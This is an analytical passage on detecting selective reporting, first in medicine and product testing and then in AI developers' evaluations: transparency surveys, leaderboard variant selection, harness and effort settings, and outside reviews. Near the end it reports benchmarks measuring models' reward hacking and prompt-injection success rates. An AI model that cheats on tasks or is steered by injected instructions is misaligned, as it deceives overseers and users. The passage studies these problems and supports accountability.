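Researchers who have no second record to compare can draw a funnel plot, which charts the results of many studies of the same question. Each study is a point, with its estimated effect on one axis and its precision, which depends mostly on the study's size, on the other. Large studies should lie close to the true effect and small ones should scatter widely on both sides of it, so the points form a funnel. If disappointing small studies are missing, one side of the funnel's wide end will be empty.

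Suppose a drug's true effect is 0.3 standard deviations and journals publish only statistically significant successes. In a trial with 400 patients, half of them on placebo, an observed effect of about 0.2 is significant, and 85 percent of such trials will reach that threshold. In a trial with 100 patients, the threshold is about 0.39, which is higher than the true effect. About 32 percent of these small trials will reach it, all of them by overestimating the effect. The average published effect will be 0.52 for the small trials and 0.33 for the large ones.

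Egger's test, named after the epidemiologist Matthias Egger, checks whether a funnel plot is lopsided. If it is, researchers may use a method called trim and fill to estimate what the average would have been with the missing studies included. The review *Sedentary behavior and cancer* does this. Both methods assume that small and large studies would agree if nothing were missing, but the true effect may differ between them. For instance, if small trials enrol sicker patients who benefit more, the plot would be lopsided even if journals had published every result. Another review, *Non-Genetic Factors and Risk of Cervical Cancer*, lists chance and real variation between studies among the possible causes of a lopsided plot.

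A funnel plot can also miss real selection. It works best when the missing studies are mainly small, but in the 2008 comparison the unpublished antidepressant trials were about as large as the published ones (medians of 146 and 153 patients). If all the trials had been the same size, selection would have raised the average effect without making small trials look better than large ones.

The excess-success test compares the number of successes with the number expected. If ten reported tests each had a 70 percent chance of a pass, about seven should pass, and all ten would pass only 2.8 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰). *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* applies this reasoning to sets of psychology experiments, building on a test that Ioannidis and Trikalinos proposed. According to the article, improper reporting is hard to identify in a single study but leaves a detectable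 pattern across a set.

The 2.8 percent figure assumes that the 70 percent pass rate is right and that the tests are independent. If the product instead passes 95 percent of the time, ten straight passes will occur 60 percent of the time. If all ten specimens came from one batch and would either all pass or all fail, ten passes are as likely as one. A careful manufacturer might also produce an unbroken run of passes by testing designs privately and submitting only a finished one for certification. This is the kind of development testing that Morrell and Day wanted to protect.

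*Evaluation of Excess Significance Bias in Animal Studies of Neurological Diseases* explains that in medical research, the chance of success has to be estimated from an assumed true effect. The obvious source is the published results, but selection may already have inflated them. This makes success look more likely than it was and so hides some of the excess of positive results. Even so, a rough calculation suggests that the test would have flagged the antidepressant literature. If the journals' effect size of 0.41 were correct and every published trial had 153 patients, half of them on placebo, about 37 of the 51 published trials should have been positive. The journals reported 48, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Researchers could have learned from this that something was wrong, but not which trials were missing or why.

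A third pattern, bunching, can appear when many products have to meet the same numerical limit. Suppose a factory may emit up to 100 units of a pollutant, and inspectors' reports contain 40 readings between 96 and 98, 70 between 98 and 100, 10 between 100 and 102, and 38 between 102 and 104. If nobody had interfered, the counts would probably change smoothly across the limit. The surplus just inside the limit and the gap just outside it suggest that someone repeated, rounded or altered readings that narrowly failed. Researchers have measured this kind of bunching in auditors' reports.

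But engineers often design products to just meet a limit. If a wall needs a 60-minute fire rating, a sensible manufacturer will make it just thick enough to last a little over an hour, so honest results will cluster there too. The cluster will be even sharper if the laboratory switches off its furnace at 60 minutes. Repeating the measurements independently can often show whether a cluster comes from design or from selective reporting. Walls that really last 62 minutes will mostly do so again, whereas walls that passed by luck will give more scattered results, some below 60 minutes.

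No purely statistical method is conclusive. Turner and colleagues noted in 2008 that there were many tests for selective reporting but that none was known to reliably detect it or rule it out, so they used the FDA's files.

### Signs in the documents

Documents can show signs of missing results even when they contain too few numbers for statistics. The simplest sign is a missing denominator, as when a brochure lists a product as having "passed three fire tests" without giving the total number of tests. The omission may be innocent; the brochure writer may have thought that readers wouldn't care, for example. But asking for the total takes little effort, and a manufacturer with nothing to hide can easily provide it.

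A gap in a series of test numbers can also suggest that a result is missing. One of the unpublished antidepressant trials, of desvenlafaxine, appeared in one review article only as an unpublished report called "Des 223", and in another, by the company's employees, as "data on file". But gaps can mislead. The desvenlafaxine trials that Turner and colleagues took from the FDA's files include numbers 304, 306, 308 and 309. They had set out to find every short-term placebo-controlled trial for depression, so 305 and 307 were presumably other kinds of study or never took place, rather than hidden failures.

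If the name or version of a product in a test report differs from the one on sale, the result may be for a different product. Kingspan's 2005 pass was for an older version of its foam. Companies also rename products for marketing reasons, so a product with a new name may be unchanged. The reader needs a list of changes, or at least a statement from the tester that there were none.

Finally, a test may appear in one edition of a record and be missing from the next. European evaluators assessed the ethoprophos brain-development study in 2005, but it was absent from the 2016 file. According to Mie and Rudén, that file did include the seven other studies of reproduction and development from the earlier approval. The missing study pointed to harm, so its absence should be questioned, even though a change of owner can explain a lost document. Anyone who had kept the earlier assessment could have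 found the gap by comparing it with the 2016 file, without access to secret records.

### When a claim rests on one test

Many product approvals depend on a single passing result, and none of these statistical methods can detect from one result whether others were left out. Funnel plots and checks for clustering just inside a limit both need multiple results.

An excess-success test also reveals little from a single pass. Suppose again that a product has a 70 percent chance of passing. A maker who tests once will have a pass to publish 70 percent of the time, and one who secretly tests five samples will have one 99.8 percent of the time. A published pass is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to come from the second maker as from the first. If a maker published one pass for each of ten such products, those ten passes would be about 35 times as likely if it had secretly tested five samples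 of each than if it had tested each once. A customer who read about Kingspan's pass had only that one result, and no calculation could have uncovered the four later failures.

These statistical methods are hard to apply to an AI model's system card, even though a card can report dozens of tests. The tests measure different abilities on different scales, so their results cannot be compared in a funnel plot. They also share a model and often a testing team, and if that team uses weak prompts throughout, all the scores will be too low. A harmless model would also score below every danger threshold. To apply the excess-success test, an analyst must know how likely each score was to fall below its threshold, which is close to the question the card is supposed to answer.

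Even when results are independent, the test needs long runs of them. Researchers often treat a probability below 10 percent as a warning, as *Risk factors for preterm birth* does, because the test easily misses an excess when there are few positive studies. If each result had a 90 percent chance of being favourable, it would take 22 favourable results in a row to bring the probability below 10 percent. Someone could also collect cards from many developers and look for scores bunched just below a threshold, provided that the developers used comparable tests and numerical thresholds. Such bunching might mean that developers had chosen among their results, or that they had released models before those models became capable enough to need stronger safeguards.

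A reader with a single model card can still look for signs of missing results by checking whether it gives the number of attempts behind each score, whether the checkpoint tested is the one on sale, and whether it omits a test that was in the previous model's card. To find out what the developer left out, the reader needs the list of runs, including the abandoned ones, or an account from someone outside the company who has seen that list.

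## Surveys of what AI developers publish about their tests

A reader can check one system card for missing attempts, versions and tests, and several research groups have made similar checks across hundreds or thousands of published results. They usually list the items a good report should contain, then count how often each one appears in the documents. Unlike an inquiry into one company, such a survey can measure how common an omission is.

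### Results with only one reporter

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these surveys, covering about 102,000 results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The researchers collected the results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. Their software then matched different names for the same model or benchmark, so that results for "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" would be grouped together.

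The collection contains 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and for 98.2 percent of them only one party had reported a result. That party was usually someone other than the model's developer. For example, OpenAI reported only 13 percent of the 213 results for its GPT-5. Developers were the sole source most often on agentic benchmarks (15.1 percent), in which a model carries out tasks with tools, and least often on safety benchmarks (0.8 percent). The safety figure is less reassuring than it looks because the collection draws on public sources, so it includes a developer's private test of weapons knowledge only if the score is public and somebody adds it.

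Turner and colleagues found the missing antidepressant trials by comparing two records of the same research. When only one party reports test results, nobody can make even the simplest such comparison, which is whether two testers got the same score.

Reuel and colleagues compared the scores that different organisations obtained when testing the same model on the same benchmark. They flagged a group of scores as divergent if the highest and lowest were more than 5 percent of the scale apart. On a test scored from 0 to 100, they would flag scores of 62 and 68 but not 62 and 66. Of the 181 groups, 94 (51.9 percent) were divergent.

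They also give a much lower figure, 7.2 percent of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporter. Since 181 groups can cover at most 181 pairs, most of the 900 evidently had no comparable scores and were counted as not divergent. The higher figure better shows how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from a tiny part of the collection.

Even a large disagreement is weak evidence that anyone picked a favourable result, because the threshold does not account for chance. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model has a 70 percent chance of answering each one correctly on any attempt. Two honest testers using identical settings would get scores more than 5 points apart about 40 percent of the time. With 1,000 questions, this would happen only about 1 percent of the time. Real models are usually more consistent on a given question, so chance differences will tend to be smaller,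 but the gap between the highest and lowest scores also grows with the number of testers.

Testers may also use different settings, or test different things under the same name. Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9 percent for Meta's Llama 3.2 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8 percent. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may not have tested the same one.

If developers were choosing their best results, their scores would tend to be more favourable than outsiders' scores where the two disagree, but the 51.9 percent figure does not show whose scores were more favourable. Selection can also leave no disagreement, because a developer that reports accurate scores on five flattering tests and omits five others will match every outsider who repeats the five it reported.

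### Missing test settings

To find out why two scores differ, someone has to repeat the test, which requires knowing its settings. For most benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues looked for only two settings, temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are) and maximum output length. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For agentic benchmarks, they also looked for the test plan and its limits, and found neither in any record.

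On 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the outsiders' records contained on average 16.6 percent of the basic settings and the developers' records contained none. The exact zero raises some doubt about the database as well as the developers, because a setting counted as missing if it was absent from the database record, even if the developer had published it in a PDF.

The same problem affects their finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of its documentation fields filled in. Among the benchmarks used on GPT-5, those with a software-generated descriptive card scored 93 percent for completeness, and the rest scored 11 percent. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card, so the median mostly reflects the two-thirds without one.

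The finding about settings has better support, because researchers who read developers' own documents found much the same. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items. Two people judged each item separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Twelve of the companies published capability tests of their main model, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

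### Capabilities, risks and social harms

Only 4 of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results when it came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability scores because these help sell the product, while a report on risks could expose them to lawsuits. The contrast between 12 and 4 fits that explanation, but it would also fit companies simply doing less risk testing, which is a different failing from withholding results.

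The index's best-known result is a fall in the average score from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Much of the fall may have occurred because the index became harder to score well on. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers revised the rest, often to make them stricter. They also scored a different set of companies, and only 7 companies prepared their own reports, down from 14 the year before. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also advises care with the comparison. Reversals by individual companies are better evidence of decline. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but stopped doing so in 2025.

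Scores like these depend heavily on the questions asked and the model chosen. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark study for the German public sector, rated 39 models on 21 documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's two freely downloadable models each scored 31 out of 42, or 74 percent. OpenAI scored 35 out of 100 in the transparency index for its o3 model, which customers could use only through the company's own service.

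In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied the reporting of tests for social harms, such as bias, leaks of private data and environmental damage. They compared 186 reports that developers had published with new models against 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They rated the reporting on seven topics from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

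Some of that gap comes from the method. The researchers searched for outside papers on these topics and kept only peer-reviewed ones, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out. A published paper about bias can be expected to describe its bias test in detail. The developers' low average is still informative, because it is below the score for even a vague mention of every topic. The survey excluded outside reports on dangers such as biological weapons, so its scores cannot be applied to tests for dangerous capabilities.

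A published model card may not describe any safety testing. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in January 2026. They found a card for 99.6 percent of the models and safety-specific fields for 75.2 percent. The safety sections were often general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of any testing. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how much its card covered safety and governance.

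### Grading reports on chemical and biological tests

The STREAM standard from McCaslin and colleagues is a more demanding checklist, with 28 criteria in six groups. The criteria cover, among other things, how many questions a test had, how many times the developer ran it, which safeguards were switched on and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Before STREAM came out, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* For most of the tests, two of the researchers graded the report independently, and all three then settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

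| Report | Published in 2025 | STREAM criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 16 April | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 22 May | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

These reports were among the most detailed at the time, so the results are not an industry average. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little to grade.

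Sixteen criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, which suggests that most of the standard is practical, but no report met the other seven. None contained an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have proved its conclusion wrong.

Some of the omissions change what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but could not judge how much danger the scores indicated. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other papers. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six, a virology test, so that comparison is biased in the model's favor.

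OpenAI's o3 report shows how the format of a test can hide a difference between models. In the virology test, a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent, so a reader of the report would have thought that o3 was no better at virology. When SecureBio, which created the test, required models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35.

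OpenAI has a good defence, because SecureBio recommended the harder version only after the o3 report was published. OpenAI also disclosed the format in the report, and the easier version gave o3 a higher score, which makes the model look more dangerous. But OpenAI did not warn that the test might have become too easy to show a difference between the two models. For another test, it had replaced multiple choice with open-ended questions and explained the change clearly.

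### Late reports and changed commitments

Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 also came out after people had started using the model. Google named Gemini 2.5 when Wan and colleagues asked companies for their main model as of May 2025, but the report that Reed and colleagues graded was published on 27 June. Google may have published other documents on the model earlier. Its release process may explain the delay. The company says it may begin with internal testing, move on to trusted testers and then open a model to a small share of users. A developer that releases a model in stages can reasonably argue about which date the report should accompany. But the risk starts when people get access, so a report tied to the final stage will be late for everyone who used the model earlier.

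Meta's reporting on bias became less detailed over successive models. Reuel and colleagues found detailed results for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vague mentions for the most recent Meta release they surveyed. They saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. They also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. One interviewee from a company said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". The interviews were anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether this explains Meta's reports.

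None of these surveys follows a single dangerous-capability test through successive system cards from the same developer. They therefore document no case of a developer dropping such a test, but this does not suggest that it never happens. Anyone who has kept the old cards could check by comparing them with later ones.

A developer can also change the standard it uses to judge results by revising its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54 percent.

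The 54 percent figure is harder to dismiss than the other low marks, because every practice behind it comes from a competitor's published framework. Low marks are unsurprising when researchers hold a young industry to the standards of much older ones. A written commitment also may not match what a company does in practice. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, which lets a developer decide after a test whether the result has crossed the threshold.

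Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments when revising their frameworks, without a clear justification. A revision may be sensible if the company has learned that a threshold was badly chosen. Without a log of changes and reasons, an outsider can't distinguish this from a company relaxing a commitment to suit its next model. In its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C+, and its evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

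### What a missing result can mean

If researchers find no result for a test in a developer's document, the developer may not have run the test, may have withheld the result, or may have published it elsewhere. It is hard to tell from a survey which of these happened, and this is the main limitation of surveys as evidence of selective presentation.

For six companies that had not prepared their own reports, Wan and colleagues searched public sources by hand and also had an AI agent search them. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 of the 100 items per company. The researchers then sent all 13 companies their draft scores, and the companies' replies and corrections raised the average score by almost 10 points, a quarter of the final average.

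Telling whether a company withheld a result or never ran the test requires evidence from inside the company. The interviews by Reuel and colleagues provide a little evidence for both explanations. One company interviewee said that evaluations are often run only if they help the product, affect business measures or satisfy a regulation, which would mean that many results never existed. Another said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". That is close to an admission of selective reporting, but it is one person's view, and the topic is very different from weapons or hacking.

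As in Dye's model, this uncertainty helps a developer that has seen a worrying score, because the developer can appear never to have tested. STREAM would reduce the uncertainty by having developers state how many times they ran each test. But readers would still have to trust that number unless a reviewer with confidential access had checked it against the developer's logs.

### Arguments against fuller disclosure

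Some details of a biological-weapons test are too dangerous to publish, and STREAM gives credit for an omitted detail if the developer says it is sensitive and a third party attests to it. Reed and colleagues add that a developer can redact the dangerous part of an example question and still show what kind of task it was, as OpenAI had done in an earlier report. Much of what the three reports lacked, such as the number of test runs and the margin of error, would not help an attacker.

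Publishing questions also risks spoiling the test, because later models may be trained on them and could then repeat the answers. This is a good reason to keep most questions private, but publishing one example would do little harm. Anthropic's Claude 4 report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, which would be a much more worrying ability.

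The objection that disclosure exposes the most open developers to the most criticism is harder to answer. Reed and colleagues could criticise OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in detail only because those companies had published detailed reports, while companies that published little were left out. The transparency index partly avoids this problem by scoring some companies that refuse to take part, such as xAI, which got 14 out of 100. But 10 of the 23 companies contacted for the index, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, received no score.

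IBM's score of 95 in the same index shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM is a weaker precedent for frontier developers. It put the total cost of building its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and it sells mainly to businesses, which have their own reasons to ask for documentation. A company with a far more capable model has more to fear from competitors and lawsuits, and probably has more results it would rather not explain. Reuel and colleagues propose standard templates and legal protection for developers who report in good faith. Legal protection would make disclosure less risky, but a developer that expected bad publicity or lost sales would still have a reason to withhold results unless its competitors had to publish the same ones.

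## Outside re-tests of AI models and the effect of test settings

A survey can count the test settings that developers leave out, but measuring how much a setting matters requires testing the same model again with one thing changed, such as the version, the surrounding software or the number of tries. Most such measurements concern general ability, where developers want high scores, rather than dangerous abilities, where they want low ones. In both cases, a model can get many different legitimate scores, so whoever chooses which one to publish can raise or lower the reported result.

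### Choosing the version

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. By 2025 Chatbot Arena had become the standard ranking of chatbots.

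In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies enter several unreleased variants of a model under aliases and publish only the score they preferred. Using votes they collected between January and March 2025, they attributed 10 private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

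Singh and colleagues could not see the final scores of these private variants, so the count shows that Meta could pick its best result, but not how much it gained by doing so. They ran a simulation and a live test to estimate the possible gain.

In the simulation, the variants of one model had an average score of 1200, and the highest score rose with the number of variants, which follows from choosing the best of several results. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives two figures that cannot both be right, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

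In a live test in March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model made by the AI company Cohere, without telling the site's operators that they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so two identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Because this difference is due to chance, a company that publishes only the higher score tends to overstate its model's performance. If the margins are the usual 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score more than 20 points above the model's true level.

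They also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both finalists for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues describe these as the extremes of the scores, so the typical gap was presumably smaller. Part of the gap may also reflect a real preference among voters for one version.

LMArena, which runs the site, also considers pre-release testing a legitimate way to find the variant that people like best, The Decoder reports. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* adds that LMArena has had rules for such testing since March 2024, and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as fresh votes arrive. Fresh votes do correct a lucky score, but more slowly if the old votes still count. LMArena used to announce a score after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. If it then collected another 2,000 and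 weighted all 4,000 equally, half of the lucky excess would remain.

More votes cannot help if the company tested one version and released another. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was in effect a golden sample, a version customised to please voters, and the only warning was the word "Experimental" in its name. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said that Meta should have made this clearer. The operator also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard.

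Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time. LMArena planned instead to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. In September 2025 it updated its policy to rank only generally available models and to log changes of method publicly. The availability rule is a good answer to golden samples. Giving every company the same freedom to test is fairer to competitors, but anyone reading a company's best score still needs to know how many other variants it tested.

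Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, and they began the study after noticing that their model appeared in fewer votes than its rivals. That is a reason to read their criticism with some care. But in its reply, LMArena doesn't deny the study's central finding that companies tested several variants before release.

### Choosing the setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The model plays through a harness, software that passes it the state of the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, has a standard harness that gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second harness, the "provider adapter", uses memory features that the model's developer designed, including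 one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter and 70.3 percent with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller breakdown for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

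| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

All twelve scores are genuine results for the same model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the highest, 99.9 percent, in its opening lines. ARC Prize published the standard result the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so nobody hid the other scores. But a customer who read only the announcement would not have known how much the harness had raised the score.

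Both harnesses are reasonable choices, because the standard one is better for comparing models from different companies and the adapter is closer to what a paying customer can get. But scores from the two are not directly comparable. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official harness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then ran Sol with the company's own memory settings and claimed that it beat Anthropic's Opus 5. Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent come from different harnesses as well as different models. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

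A developer can also choose the settings for a competitor's model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that Astra ran at its "xhigh" setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model took over. The maximum setting probably helped Fable's score, but it also made Fable look expensive.

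ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses on its leaderboard and labels each one. This takes little extra work once somebody has run the tests, and readers can choose the score that fits their question. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability, a cautious reader would use the adapter's score, because people who misuse a model can use its memory features too.

### Counting one try or several

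A developer can change a test result without running new tests by changing what counts as success. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and had the models answer them repeatedly.

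The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. They solved every family of question variants if one success in four tries was enough. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average for these five models fell to 86 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

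Some drop in the score is inevitable when a model has to be right on every try. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, independently on each try, will get four tries in a row right only 89 percent of the time. But a single-try score can overstate a model's reliability in ordinary work as well as in a weapons test. A hospital that wants to automate a routine task needs to know how consistently the model gets it right.

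Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the 86 percent does not estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. They disclose this filter, which suits a test meant to find weaknesses. The figure would be misleading only if someone quoted it as a failure rate for everyday work. The researchers work at Google, whose models were among those tested.

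### Choosing how hard to try

The ARC-AGI-3 results also show how much elicitation can affect a score. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent at low effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a safety threshold of 50 percent, a developer using the low setting could have reported a score well below the threshold for a model capable of exceeding it. The test consists of games, so the gap may differ in size on tests of biology or hacking.

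Cost would not have justified using the weaker setting here, because the low-effort run cost about $38,000 and the maximum-effort run about $26,000. But raising a single setting does not reliably show the model's limit. With no reasoning, Astra scored 35.2 percent, twice its score at low effort, and with the adapter, effort made almost no difference. A tester who wants to find a model's limit has to try several combinations of settings and report which ones they tried.

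Testing gpt-oss-120b only as released would not have shown how capable other people could make it, because anyone can download the model and train it further. Before the release, OpenAI found that the default model was below its indicative thresholds for "High" capability, a level in its safety framework. It then trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls malicious fine-tuning. The paper reports that the further-trained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the High level.

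This is the opposite of weak elicitation, since OpenAI worked to raise a score that it presumably hoped would stay low. But OpenAI still decided how much effort to put in and when to stop, so it asked outside groups, including the non-profit METR, to examine the method. OpenAI says it wanted the method reviewed rather than repeated because the training took so many resources. That is reasonable, though a reviewer who runs no experiments has to rely on what the developer provides. METR initially received a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from o4-mini, a different model on which OpenAI had first tried the method.

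OpenAI also limited the scope to recommendations that concerned elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk and were feasible within 14 working days. METR (2025) did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea, and nobody asked it what a group might achieve with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR counts eight, plus one urgent recommendation that it considers only partly addressed. OpenAI followed five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. So METR had more effect on how hard OpenAI tried to elicit abilities than on which abilities it measured.

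One of the changes, a correction to ProtocolQA, lowered scores. METR had asked for extra checks on this test of laboratory troubleshooting because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, and a model that beat them there too might have counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overstated performance. OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models, which is the right way to handle an error whose correction happens to favour the developer.

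The urgent item that remains partly open is METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had registered them. Pre-registration protects readers by letting them check that nobody changed the threshold after seeing the scores. They cannot check an undisclosed threshold, even if the company followed it. METR suggests a compromise in which developers update their thresholds but share them with the public or reviewers before testing begins.

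METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its published account. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but that it removed one reference at OpenAI's request. The reference, in its discussion of these thresholds, was to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. Readers know that something was removed and roughly what it concerned. The British Board of Agrément knew less than that about Arconic's cassette test.

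### Giving every model the same test

When an outside tester gives every model the same tasks, a developer can no longer choose the prompt, the number of tries or the measure. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

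A difference that large between the extremes is very unlikely to be due to chance. Differences near the top are less certain. Astra's rate of 0.8 percent implies more than a hundred runs, but if it had cheated once in 125, for instance, its true rate could still be about 4 percent. Even a true rate of 0.8 percent would matter. Gray Swan argues in its report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that the rate should be very close to zero because agents have such opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8 percent per opportunity, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once.

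Developers can still choose which results to quote when all models take the same tests. On the tracker's test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads, two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time within 15 attempts. Google could advertise that result and leave out Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating, while OpenAI could mention the cheating and leave out the prompt injection result. Readers can easily catch such omissions, however, because the tracker publishes the results side by side.

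Testers also make choices that may differ, and scores from different sources often disagree. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, at 11 percent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 percent. On Gray Swan's test, Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 percent of the time and four OpenAI models cheated less. The two organisations may not have tested the same OpenAI models, so the difference in ranking is hard to interpret. Both found that Grok cheats a lot. The percentages depend too much on the test scenarios to be treated as a property of the model alone.

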